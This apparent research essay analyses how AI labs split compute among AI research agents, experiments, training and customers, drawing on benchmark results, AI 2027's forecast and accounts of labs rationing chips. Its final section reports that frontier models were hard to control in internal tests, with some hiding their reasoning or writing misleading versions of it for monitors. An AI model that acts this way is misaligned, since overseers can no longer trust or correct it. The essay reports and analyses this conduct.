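In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the model acts as a researcher that describes experiments in words and draws conclusions from the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each run has up to 40 hours of chip time, and 120 hours in total, to get the best possible score on one of eight research problems. The problems include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked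 under the same rules with the same coding agent but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The result is a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs ÷ chip time the model needs, for the same score

The comparison uses the final score of the model or the expert, whichever did worse. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between problems. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

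OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 billion on research staff in 2025 and at least $10.6 billion on research compute. Replacing every researcher with equally good AI would save up to $4.6 billion, minus the cost of running the AI. If $9 billion of the compute went to experiments and AI ran them 2.3 times as efficiently, the gain would be equivalent to another $11.7 billion of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn caution, however, that they measured time on a single chip, so their result means that a lab could get the same answer sooner on the same hardware. A lab that runs thousands of experiments side by side might gain more or less.

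AI labor can also substitute for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began predicting results and listing reasons to stop an experiment early. Its compute multiplier rose by 38%, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include no improvement. Total cost rose by 53%, or about $140 per run. On one H100 at $2.50 an hour, the extra thinking would save about $28 of chip time. If the same experiments needed 1,000 chips, it would save about $28,000. Labs that run large experiments therefore have good reason to spend generously on the agents that plan them.

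The result may not carry over fully to a lab's real work. The test problems have clear scores and quick feedback, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest human experts were also better than the models at judging whether a small improvement was noise. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified had an entirely new component, but neither did any of the human submissions.

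However, the models had far smaller budgets. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. In early tests, better use of cached prompts alone had cut the cost of running the researcher model about fivefold without affecting its results.

The $282 also suggests how spending might divide between AI labor and experiments when AI does all the work. If a run used its full 40 hours of chip time, the chip cost $100 and the agents' tokens cost $182 at list prices. But at an 85% margin, Anthropic would pay only about $27 to generate those tokens, so AI labor would be 21% of its compute cost for the run. If each experiment used 100 chips and the agents did no extra work, that share would fall to 0.3%. The share depends heavily on the size of the experiments, and it could stay small even if AI does most of a lab's research.

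### The present share

OpenAI's disclosures allow a rough estimate of internal AI labor's share of compute in August 2026. They don't include the number of researchers, but $4.6 billion would pay for about 3,000 at $1.5 million each, including stock. If an agent-workday is eight hours, 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher come to about 25 agent-hours. At an API price of $50 an hour, that is $1,240 per researcher per day, well below the heaviest users' $7,000.

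OpenAI's own cost depends on its gross margin, which it reported as 33% for 2025 and projected at about 61% for 2026. The shares below are of the $50 billion it expected to spend on computing in 2026.

| Assumed use in August 2026, as an annual rate | Value at API prices | Share at a 61% margin | Share at a 33% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,240 per researcher on 250 workdays | $0.9 billion | 0.7% | 1.2% |
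| $7,000 per researcher every day | $7.7 billion | 6% | 10% |

The top row is the better estimate. Its weakest input is the $50, which comes from an Anthropic model and assumes that agents are constantly busy. The bottom row assumes that every researcher matched the heaviest users, including on weekends, so it probably overstates the researchers' total. Neither row covers the rest of OpenAI's staff or automated systems that run without a researcher, such as agents that monitor other agents.

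Anthropic hasn't disclosed comparable figures, but the same rate of use would have given it a similar share. Its personnel costs of $1.857 billion in the second quarter would pay for about 5,000 people at $1.5 million a year each. If each of them had used $1,240 of tokens per workday, the cost to Anthropic would have been about $60 million a quarter, or 0.6% of its third-quarter compute expense. Neither estimate is a good guide to Google DeepMind's share, because its chips and costs are different.

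The August figures are already out of date. If OpenAI's usage kept doubling every month, it would have grown about elevenfold by early December, to 8–14% of a fleet of the same size. It may well have grown more slowly. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue, so adding more agents doesn't always help. Falling prices would also reduce the cost of a given amount of work.

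The evidence supports a range of about 1% to 15% for the share of OpenAI's compute used by AI working inside the lab in late 2026. The lower end assumes that growth nearly stopped after August. The upper end is only an extrapolation, and the true share could be higher if large automated projects don't appear in the researchers' usage figures. For comparison, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab will use about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers at the end of 2027.

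## AI 2027's forecast of the split during a takeoff

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass humans by the end of that year. A supplement, the *Compute Forecast* by Romeo Dean, estimates how the leading company would divide its compute during this period. In the last quarter of 2027, 35% of the compute goes to experiments and only 6% to running the AI researchers. AI 2027 labels this part "a best guess not an informed forecast."

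| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customer inference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
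| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average fleet, H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |

The last column describes the version of the scenario in which the company keeps racing. Dean lists synthetic data separately from research experiments. Together, they rise from 24% of compute in 2024 to 57% at the end of 2027.

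The forecast's summary gives customers about 20% of compute at the end of 2027, but its table gives 13%. The table's figure is more believable because the shares there add up to 100%; with 20%, they would add up to 107%. Dean also writes that customers will use about 2 million H100 equivalents, which is 13% of the 15 million total.

### How Dean chose the numbers

The 2024 column is an estimate for OpenAI. For customer inference, Dean started from a tweet by Sam Altman, its chief executive, that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day in February 2024. Dean assumed usage grew quickly and averaged about 2 trillion tokens a day over the year, counting both users' input and the models' output. That would take about 75,000 H100s, or 30% of the fleet, although the table lists 33%.

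Dean assumed that OpenAI used 100,000 chips for four months to train a large new model and another 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. That averages to 54,000 chips over the year, or 22% of the fleet. Dean doesn't itemize the rest of the 40% assigned to training. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, so Dean's training category is probably too large or includes many trial runs.

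The other 2024 figures are looser guesses. Dean estimated 50,000 chips for synthetic data, enough to produce about 35 trillion tokens of training text, and 10,000 for experiments. He estimated about 1,000 for research automation, which works out to 16 minutes of AI writing per employee per day.

In the scenario, the company starts no large new model in 2027 and instead keeps improving the one it trained in 2026, so training compute grows more slowly than total compute and its share falls. AI researchers come up with more ideas than the company can test, so experiments become the bottleneck. Dean keeps AI labor at 6% of compute because a larger share would add AI researchers, who are already plentiful, and leave fewer chips for their experiments.

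AI 2027 forecasts that between 2026 and the end of 2027, the share of the lab's compute used for experiments will rise by 29 percentage points, while the share for training falls by 20 and the share for customers by 15. Compute for experiments grows 22-fold, from 240,000 to 5.25 million H100 equivalents, because its share grows by a factor of 5.8 and the lab's total compute by a factor of 3.75.

### How many AI researchers the 6% would run

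In Dean's detailed table, 300,000 AI researchers work at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 work at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives higher figures, with a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 2.6 times as much text as the table's year-end figures imply, from the same share of compute, and Dean doesn't explain the difference.

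The calculation depends more on memory than on arithmetic. For every token a model generates, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the cached text of each session from memory. The amount of memory limits how many sessions can run at once, and the speed of reading from it limits how fast they run.

Dean imagines a custom inference chip with the computing power of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes in a compact format. With some memory held in reserve, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for 440 sessions of 25 gigabytes each. Generating one token in every session requires reading the model and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, so each session runs at 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

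The company could also spread each copy of the model over ten chips and give it only ten sessions, each running at about 1,350 tokens per second. With 1,000 chips, it could run either 440,000 slow researchers or 1,000 researchers that are 30 times as fast but produce 93% less text in total. Dean expects the company to choose something in between. The numbers improve during 2027 because the fleet grows and better algorithms shrink the model to 2 trillion parameters.

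AI 2027 forecasts that each AI researcher will use about 1.7 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, close to what a Claude Fable 5 agent needs today. But it expects these researchers to accomplish far more than that agent, speeding up AI progress 4-fold in the first quarter of 2027 and 2,000-fold in the last.

### Dividing compute between AI labor and experiments

A simple formula can show why the researchers might deserve less compute than their experiments:

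research output = L^a × E^(1−a)

L is the compute for AI labor, E is the compute for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Increasing L by 1% raises output by about a%, and increasing E by 1% raises it by about (1 − a)%. The lab should move chips between the two uses until an extra chip adds the same amount in both. An extra chip adds a × output ÷ L in labor and (1 − a) × output ÷ E in experiments. These are equal when L ÷ E = a ÷ (1 − a), so the best share of L + E for labor is a.

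Dean didn't use this formula, but the split of 6% to 35% at the end of 2027 would be best if a were about 0.15. Suppose a is 0.15 and a lab has 1 million H100 equivalents to divide between the two uses.

| AI labor | Experiments | Output compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 950,000 | 93% |
| 150,000 | 850,000 | 100% |
| 300,000 | 700,000 | 94% |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 76% |
| 850,000 | 150,000 | 30% |

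Doubling the optimal labor share or cutting it by two-thirds would reduce the lab's output by only 6–7%. An even split would reduce it by almost a quarter.

Nobody has measured the exponent *a* for AI researchers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) gives a much higher value, but it needs some caution because an AI model writes the blog it appears on. It reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If 0.55 also applied to AI labor, a lab that gave AI labor 15% of the compute would get only 65% of the output it could have had with the best split.

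The formula also leaves out training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats training, experiments and inference as separate places where a compute shortage could slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor, but leaves the division of compute among all its roles to future work.

### When labor can't replace experiments

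Under this formula, better AI researchers don't change the best split. If each chip of AI labor became ten times as productive, output would rise by a factor of 10^0.15, or about 1.41, and labor's best share would still be 15%. The share stays the same because of the formula's assumption about how easily one input can replace the other.

Economists measure that with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. In the formula above, σ is exactly 1. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a lab short of chips could make up for it with more careful thinking. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, where an extra driver without a truck adds nothing.

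When AI labor becomes q times as productive per chip, the best ratio of labor compute to experiment compute is multiplied by q^(σ−1). The table shows the best split after AI labor becomes ten times as productive, for a lab that starts with 30% for labor and 70% for experiments.

| σ | Best share for AI labor afterward |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 81% |

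If AI researchers and experiments are complements, the lab needs fewer chips to generate ideas for its experiments and can use the rest to run more experiments. If they are substitutes, the lab should put nearly all its compute into AI researchers, because they now produce more progress per chip.

Dean's forecast is consistent with AI labor and experiments being complements. Labor's share of the compute split between the two falls from 30% in early 2027 to 15% at the end of the year, while the AI researchers improve enormously. If the elasticity of substitution σ were 0.5, that drop would be optimal if the researchers became about six times as productive per chip, which is a small improvement by the scenario's standards.

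### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

The main attempt to measure σ for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labor means human staff here. The method is to see how much research compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to wages:

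ln(research compute ÷ employees) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu worried that raw compute was the wrong input. Useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so a lab could have far more compute and still be unable to run more experiments near the frontier. Their alternative model therefore counts experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

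The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over some years wages double, the price of computing falls by 90%, and the computing needed to train a frontier model grows 100-fold. The lab also increases its research compute per employee 100-fold.

- Measured in raw compute, labor has become 20 times as expensive relative to chips, and the lab has responded by using 100 times as many operations per employee. That is a strong response, with a σ of about 1.5.
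- Measured in frontier-sized experiments, each one costs ten times as much as before, so labor has become five times *cheaper* by comparison. The lab still runs the same number of experiments per employee. It hasn't responded to the price at all, so σ is zero.

A lack of yearly data on research compute seriously weakens the estimate near zero. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on The Information's report of OpenAI's 2024 spending. The number of frontier experiments a lab can run is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption keeps it constant. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, since most of what OpenAI called training that year was probably experiments.

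The higher estimate isn't very stable either.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say these checks give similar results. However, 0.89 is on the other side of 1, although its margin of error includes 1.

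Evidence on individual discoveries suggests that the truth lies between the two models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which fits the frontier model's assumption that experiments come to need more compute. But spending on compute has recently grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so if the doubling has continued, those labs can run more such experiments each year rather than the same number.

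The best split depends heavily on which estimate is right. If σ were 2.58, the lab in the earlier example should raise AI labor from 30% to 94% of the compute it divides between the two uses, and Dean's 6% would be far too low. Even 6% may be too much if σ is near zero. Both estimates describe human staff in years when AI did little of the work, whereas a lab with almost unlimited AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions this possibility but doesn't include it in its calculations.

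### The forecast against 2026

Dean's totals have held up well, and if anything they were too cautious about money.

| | Forecast | What happened or what companies expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100 equivalents | OpenAI grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million during the year (Epoch AI) |
| Compute spending, 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI expected $50 billion |
| Revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | OpenAI expected $36 billion; Anthropic had $33 billion in nine months |
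| Serving share, 2025 | 30% | OpenAI about 38–51%, Anthropic about 40% |
| Serving share, 2026 | 28% | Anthropic 27–31% in the first half; OpenAI's projections imply 32% |

The forecast came very close to the actual serving share for 2026, but this was partly luck. Dean expected a slow decline from 33%, whereas the share rose in 2025 before it fell.

AI labor's share of compute may be ahead of the forecast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, proposes that labs publish figures on their compute use and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research was about 70% of all compute, that is about 8%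 of the total, twice Dean's forecast of 4% for 2026 and already above the 6% forecast for late 2027.

That comparison is unreliable because "AI-driven research" could include the experiments that agents start as well as the agents themselves. It probably includes more than the agents, since they alone would need less than 1% of Anthropic's compute if Anthropic used them at OpenAI's August rate. Anthropic also gave safety work 6% of its research compute that week, while Dean expected alignment to get 3% of internal work in 2026.

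The forecast for training runs looks weakest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that compute was growing mostly on schedule, but that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. They stress that they are very unsure. If they are right, labs have put their new chips into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers sooner than Dean expected.

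Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed overall at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. By November, however, AI appeared to be speeding up Anthropic's progress more than the scenario had forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI had raised Anthropic's rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, a speedup that AI 2027 had forecast for five months later.

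According to Barlark, METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months in the same report. However, one Anthropic researcher said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Both could be true if Anthropic keeps adding research chips as fast as its agents produce things to test.

### Revisions to the split

The AI Futures Project has changed how it models experiments, but it doesn't appear to have replaced Dean's table. Its forecast of when AI would automate coding originally counted only labor as an input to research. The December 2025 version added experiment compute, which delayed the projected date by about a year. Slower expected growth in compute and staff delayed it by another year. In the new model, further coding improvements matter less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments.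 The model also treats research taste, the ability that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, separately from coding. It assumes a split of compute between AI labor and experiments instead of calculating the best one.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute and let auditors check it. Its sample disclosure, from November 2026, is the closest thing to a new split. The sample allocates 64% of compute to research that makes AI more capable, 19% to customers, 4% to other research and 4% to checking for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also supplies training data.

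This split is an illustration, and it doesn't separate AI labor from experiments or training. Still, the customers' 19% is close to the 20% that Dean forecast for early 2027. In a second example, a lab that has deliberately slowed down gives 51% of its compute to customers and 20% to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share for making AI more capable at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

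### Why customers keep some of the chips

In Dean's forecast, the company keeps serving customers for commercial reasons even as AI research accelerates 2,000-fold. AI 2027 projects $100 billion in compute costs and $140 billion in revenue in 2027, increasingly from businesses that use AI as a remote worker. Dean expects customer inference to grow roughly in line with revenue, from 75,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to about 2 million.

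The *share* falls because research gets priority for new chips and because the company delays releasing its best models, which are more valuable as researchers. Dean adds that the company could sell a few institutions early access to sensitive capabilities, such as cyber defense, at high prices, which would bring in money without using much compute.

The forecast's finances are plausible. Customers use an average of 17% of the fleet in 2027, so serving them would cost about $17 billion of the fleet's $100 billion cost. That implies an inference gross margin of 88%, close to the 85% that SemiAnalysis reported for Anthropic in 2026. Revenue from a sixth of the chips would therefore cover the cost of the rest, and a company that stopped serving customers for a year would have to replace $140 billion in revenue.

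The commercial argument is much weaker over a few months, because revenue earned in October mostly pays for chips the company already has or ones that will arrive later. If the company expected years of progress within a quarter, it might borrow money or miss payments to get there sooner. The forecast cuts customer inference slightly, from a peak of about 2.2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2027 to just under 2 million in the fourth, its only decline. Moving the rest to experiments would increase their compute by 37%, and Dean doesn't explain why the company would stop at a 10% cut.

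The company might not believe its own forecasts strongly enough to give up its income. AI 2027 describes how the takeoff ends, but executives in the middle of 2027 would see a speedup of 10 or 50 times, with no guarantee that it would continue.

A government might also require labs to reserve compute for customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share for customers to slow research down. In Gan's model, a lab divides its chips among customers, safety research and making AI more capable, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose during a takeoff. In one case with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the takeoff lowers the chance to 51%. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works,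 but it gives a lab a reason to divert compute from customers without using it to speed up the takeoff.

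## How labs have chosen between research and customers when chips ran short

AI 2027 forecasts that research will take a growing share of a lab's chips, leaving a smaller share for customers. So far, when chips have run short, OpenAI has tended to protect its existing customers, and at least once it took chips from research to serve them. Microsoft and Google have each held back capacity from cloud customers, partly for research. The companies have described these decisions mostly without saying how many chips were involved.

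| Decision | Who lost capacity | Who gained it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025: viral image generator | Research | ChatGPT users |
| OpenAI, August 2025: launch of GPT-5 | New API customers, who came last | Paying ChatGPT users, who came first |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | Azure customers | Its own products and research |
| OpenAI, March 2026: closure of Sora | People who made AI videos | Coding and business products |
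| Google, October 2026 | Google Cloud customers | Frontier research |

### OpenAI's image generator and GPT-5

In March 2025, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and demand for it far exceeded what the company's chips could support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a December video that the company met the demand by making "some very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research." He called this "sacrificing the future for the present." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* and Newcomer's *OpenAI Is Basically Begging for GPUs Now* (2025) both covered the video.

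Brockman was arguing for more data centers, so he had a reason to emphasize the pain. Gizmodo also took his account as an excuse for falling behind Google, whose Gemini 3 had just impressed the industry. Still, the basic claim is believable because it fits the unplanned rise in OpenAI's serving costs that year. It also means that at least some research chips could serve customers at short notice. Moving chips from customers to research may be harder, because OpenAI serves many customers from cheaper hardware than it uses for training.

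OpenAI ran short again in August, after it released GPT-5. Traffic to its API, the service through which outside developers use its models, doubled within 48 hours and reached the limit of the company's compute, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Altman then published an order of priorities, which The Stack quotes:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total usage than they had before GPT-5.
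2. API customers would get the capacity that OpenAI had already allocated or promised, enough for about 30% more API growth.
3. Free ChatGPT users would get a better service.
4. New API demand beyond that would come last.

Revenue alone can't explain this order, because OpenAI ranked improving a free product above serving new customers who were ready to pay. It seems to have put the people who already relied on it ahead of new sales. New API customers may not have had to wait long, because Altman expected the fleet to roughly double in five months. At that pace, total capacity grows by 30% in about two months.

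Research isn't on the list, so the order doesn't show whether research lost any compute this time. Altman said that week that OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't pay for training, and that it would always be training the next model. OpenAI evidently treated research as a separate priority, even with customers waiting.

### Are research budgets fixed in advance?

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that there is constant competition for compute inside labs, and wondered whether they run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected in the comments that research compute "does not directly trade against inference compute so elastically." The reader said each research team gets a budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy nearly all the time.

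The reader gave no evidence, but OpenAI's own descriptions partly fit that account. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects and use the ranking to allocate compute. Exploratory research gets more compute than training the models that OpenAI releases. By June 2026, the company was concentrating on fewer projects. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that each research group has three to five big bets, which get large blocks of compute, and that managers also have pools of compute to use as they like.

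A team's compute budget is therefore more or less fixed between reviews, but not very secure. Chen described researchers making "backroom deals" for chips. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, and that those not working on language models were often refused or got too little to test their ideas. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute.

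Chen's reviews divide research compute among projects, but they don't set the total, which is what matters when compute is diverted from research to customers. The best evidence on the total is from March 2025, when OpenAI cut research compute because demand for a product surged. A conclusion drawn from the reviews may therefore be right for an ordinary week but wrong for an emergency.

OpenAI has also failed to give researchers compute it had promised them. In 2023 it said it would spend four years giving its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got this share and received far less through the regular budget, which the company reassessed quarterly. The promise may have been smaller than it sounds. If "secured" meant the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023,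 a fifth of that was only about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025.

The reader's point about queues actually makes diverting customers' chips to research look more useful. If research teams always have experiments waiting, they could use the chips as soon as they got them. The reader also expected automation to add little, because AI researchers wouldn't soon have better ideas than the average human researcher. That looks less convincing now that Jaffe and Sherburn have found that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts.

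### The closure of Sora

OpenAI first rationed its video app, Sora, and then decided to close it. In late 2025, it limited free users to six videos a day. "Our GPUs are melting," Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote in a post quoted in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company told employees on March 24, 2026, that it would close the app, the website and the developer API.

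Disney also lost its deal with OpenAI, under which it would have licensed more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invested $1 billion in the company. No money had changed hands when the deal ended.

OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products that use a lot of compute. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* explains that video is especially compute-intensive because each clip takes minutes to generate and needs much more processing than text or images. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day, while its users fell from about a million to 500,000.

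At $1 million a day, Sora would have cost $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026. That daily sum pays for about 21,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. But spread over half a million users, it comes to $730 each per year, compared with PitchBook's estimate of about $3.20 for a nonpaying ChatGPT user. The comparison is rough because the press figures don't define a "user," but a better definition would have to change the result by a factor of more than 200 to close the gap.

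In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so OpenAI had to develop two kinds of model. It kept its image generator, which is based on GPT. Sora also had copyright trouble and falling use, so it might have closed even if chips had been plentiful.

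The Decoder reports that OpenAI redirected the compute to coding, business and agent products. It also cut video research, canceling training runs for new video models, although the Sora team continued some research to help robots understand the physical world. OpenAI thus appears to have mostly moved chips from customers who brought in little money to customers who would bring in more.

### Opportunity cost and Microsoft's priorities

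Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that opportunity cost explains decisions like these. Unlike a factory, which has to buy more raw material for every extra item it makes, an AI company has already paid for its chips, and the electricity to run them costs much less than the chips did. The main cost of using a chip for one purpose is therefore what the company could have gained by using it for another.

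By SemiAnalysis's figures, a megawatt that serves Anthropic's customers brings in about $60 million a year and costs about $9 million. If customers wanted all the capacity Anthropic could offer, moving that megawatt to research would lose the $60 million without saving the $9 million, so the research would have to be worth more than $60 million a year to justify the move. Some chips might have no paying work at night or after a rival's release, and using them for research would then cost Anthropic much less.

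In the second half of 2025, Microsoft put its own products and research ahead of Azure customers, so Azure grew less than investors expected. Thompson recounts that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the choice by saying that Microsoft's own products have higher gross margins and earn more profit over the time a customer stays.

Nadella's argument is about which customers to serve, and Microsoft gains from following it even if the company never improves a model. The argument can't directly justify research, which has no customers and no margin. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, defended the chips used for research as a long-term investment in new products and in the AI researchers Microsoft had hired. A lab in a takeoff would need a reason more like Hood's for giving chips to research, because on margins alone, Anthropic should serve any customer who pays well above the cost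 of the chips.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Its stated reason was security. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that similar models would soon reach people who might misuse them. It wanted to use the model for defense first.

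Thompson supported using Mythos to fix software but thought that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the restriction. One was opportunity cost, since Anthropic was already short of compute for its existing models and users were complaining that it had made Claude less capable over the previous month. Opening Mythos to subscribers who don't pay per use would have made the shortage much worse.

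The complaints are weak evidence of rationing, since a model can seem worse for many reasons, but Thompson's point about subscriptions doesn't depend on them. A subscriber who switched to a more demanding model would use more chips without paying Anthropic more.

Thompson's other reason was pricing power. Anthropic had accused MiniMax and two other Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's output, and the labs would have found it much harder to copy a model that only a few organizations could use.

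Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to organizations that could use it to secure software makes more sense if the company really was worried about attacks than if it was only short of chips. To deal with a shortage, it could have left Mythos out of its subscriptions and charged everyone else enough to keep demand within its capacity. The shortage may still have made the decision easier, because every customer Anthropic turned away left more chips for the others.

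The timing of the wider release fits both explanations. Anthropic began renting SpaceX's chips in May and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, in June. By then the company had more compute and better protection against misuse.

Later events strengthened the security case for the cautious release, and Thompson accepted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that it was justified. Someone apparently got around the new model's safeguards shortly after its release. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

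### Withholding a model and diverting compute

Restricting access to a model doesn't by itself give research more chips. Suppose a lab uses 30 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers. If it keeps its newest model to itself and customers go on using the previous one, serving them still takes 30 units. To give research more, the lab would have to cut serving to, say, 15 units and move the other 15 to research. It could do that while offering its best model to everyone, by setting lower usage limits.

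Anthropic uses a model it has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an August report in which the company said its staff used "Model 2" and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, although the gain was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Chips running Model 2 count as research compute, but this use didn't necessarily leave fewer chips for customers, because Anthropic was adding capacity quickly and its staff would otherwise have used another model.

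In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman also suggested that safety work was falling behind the model's abilities. OpenAI limited the release in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

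By November, employees at both companies were debating whether to make this permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and researchers reported models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought future frontier models should stay inside the companies. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

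OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," because its responsibility also covers training and its own use of the models. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

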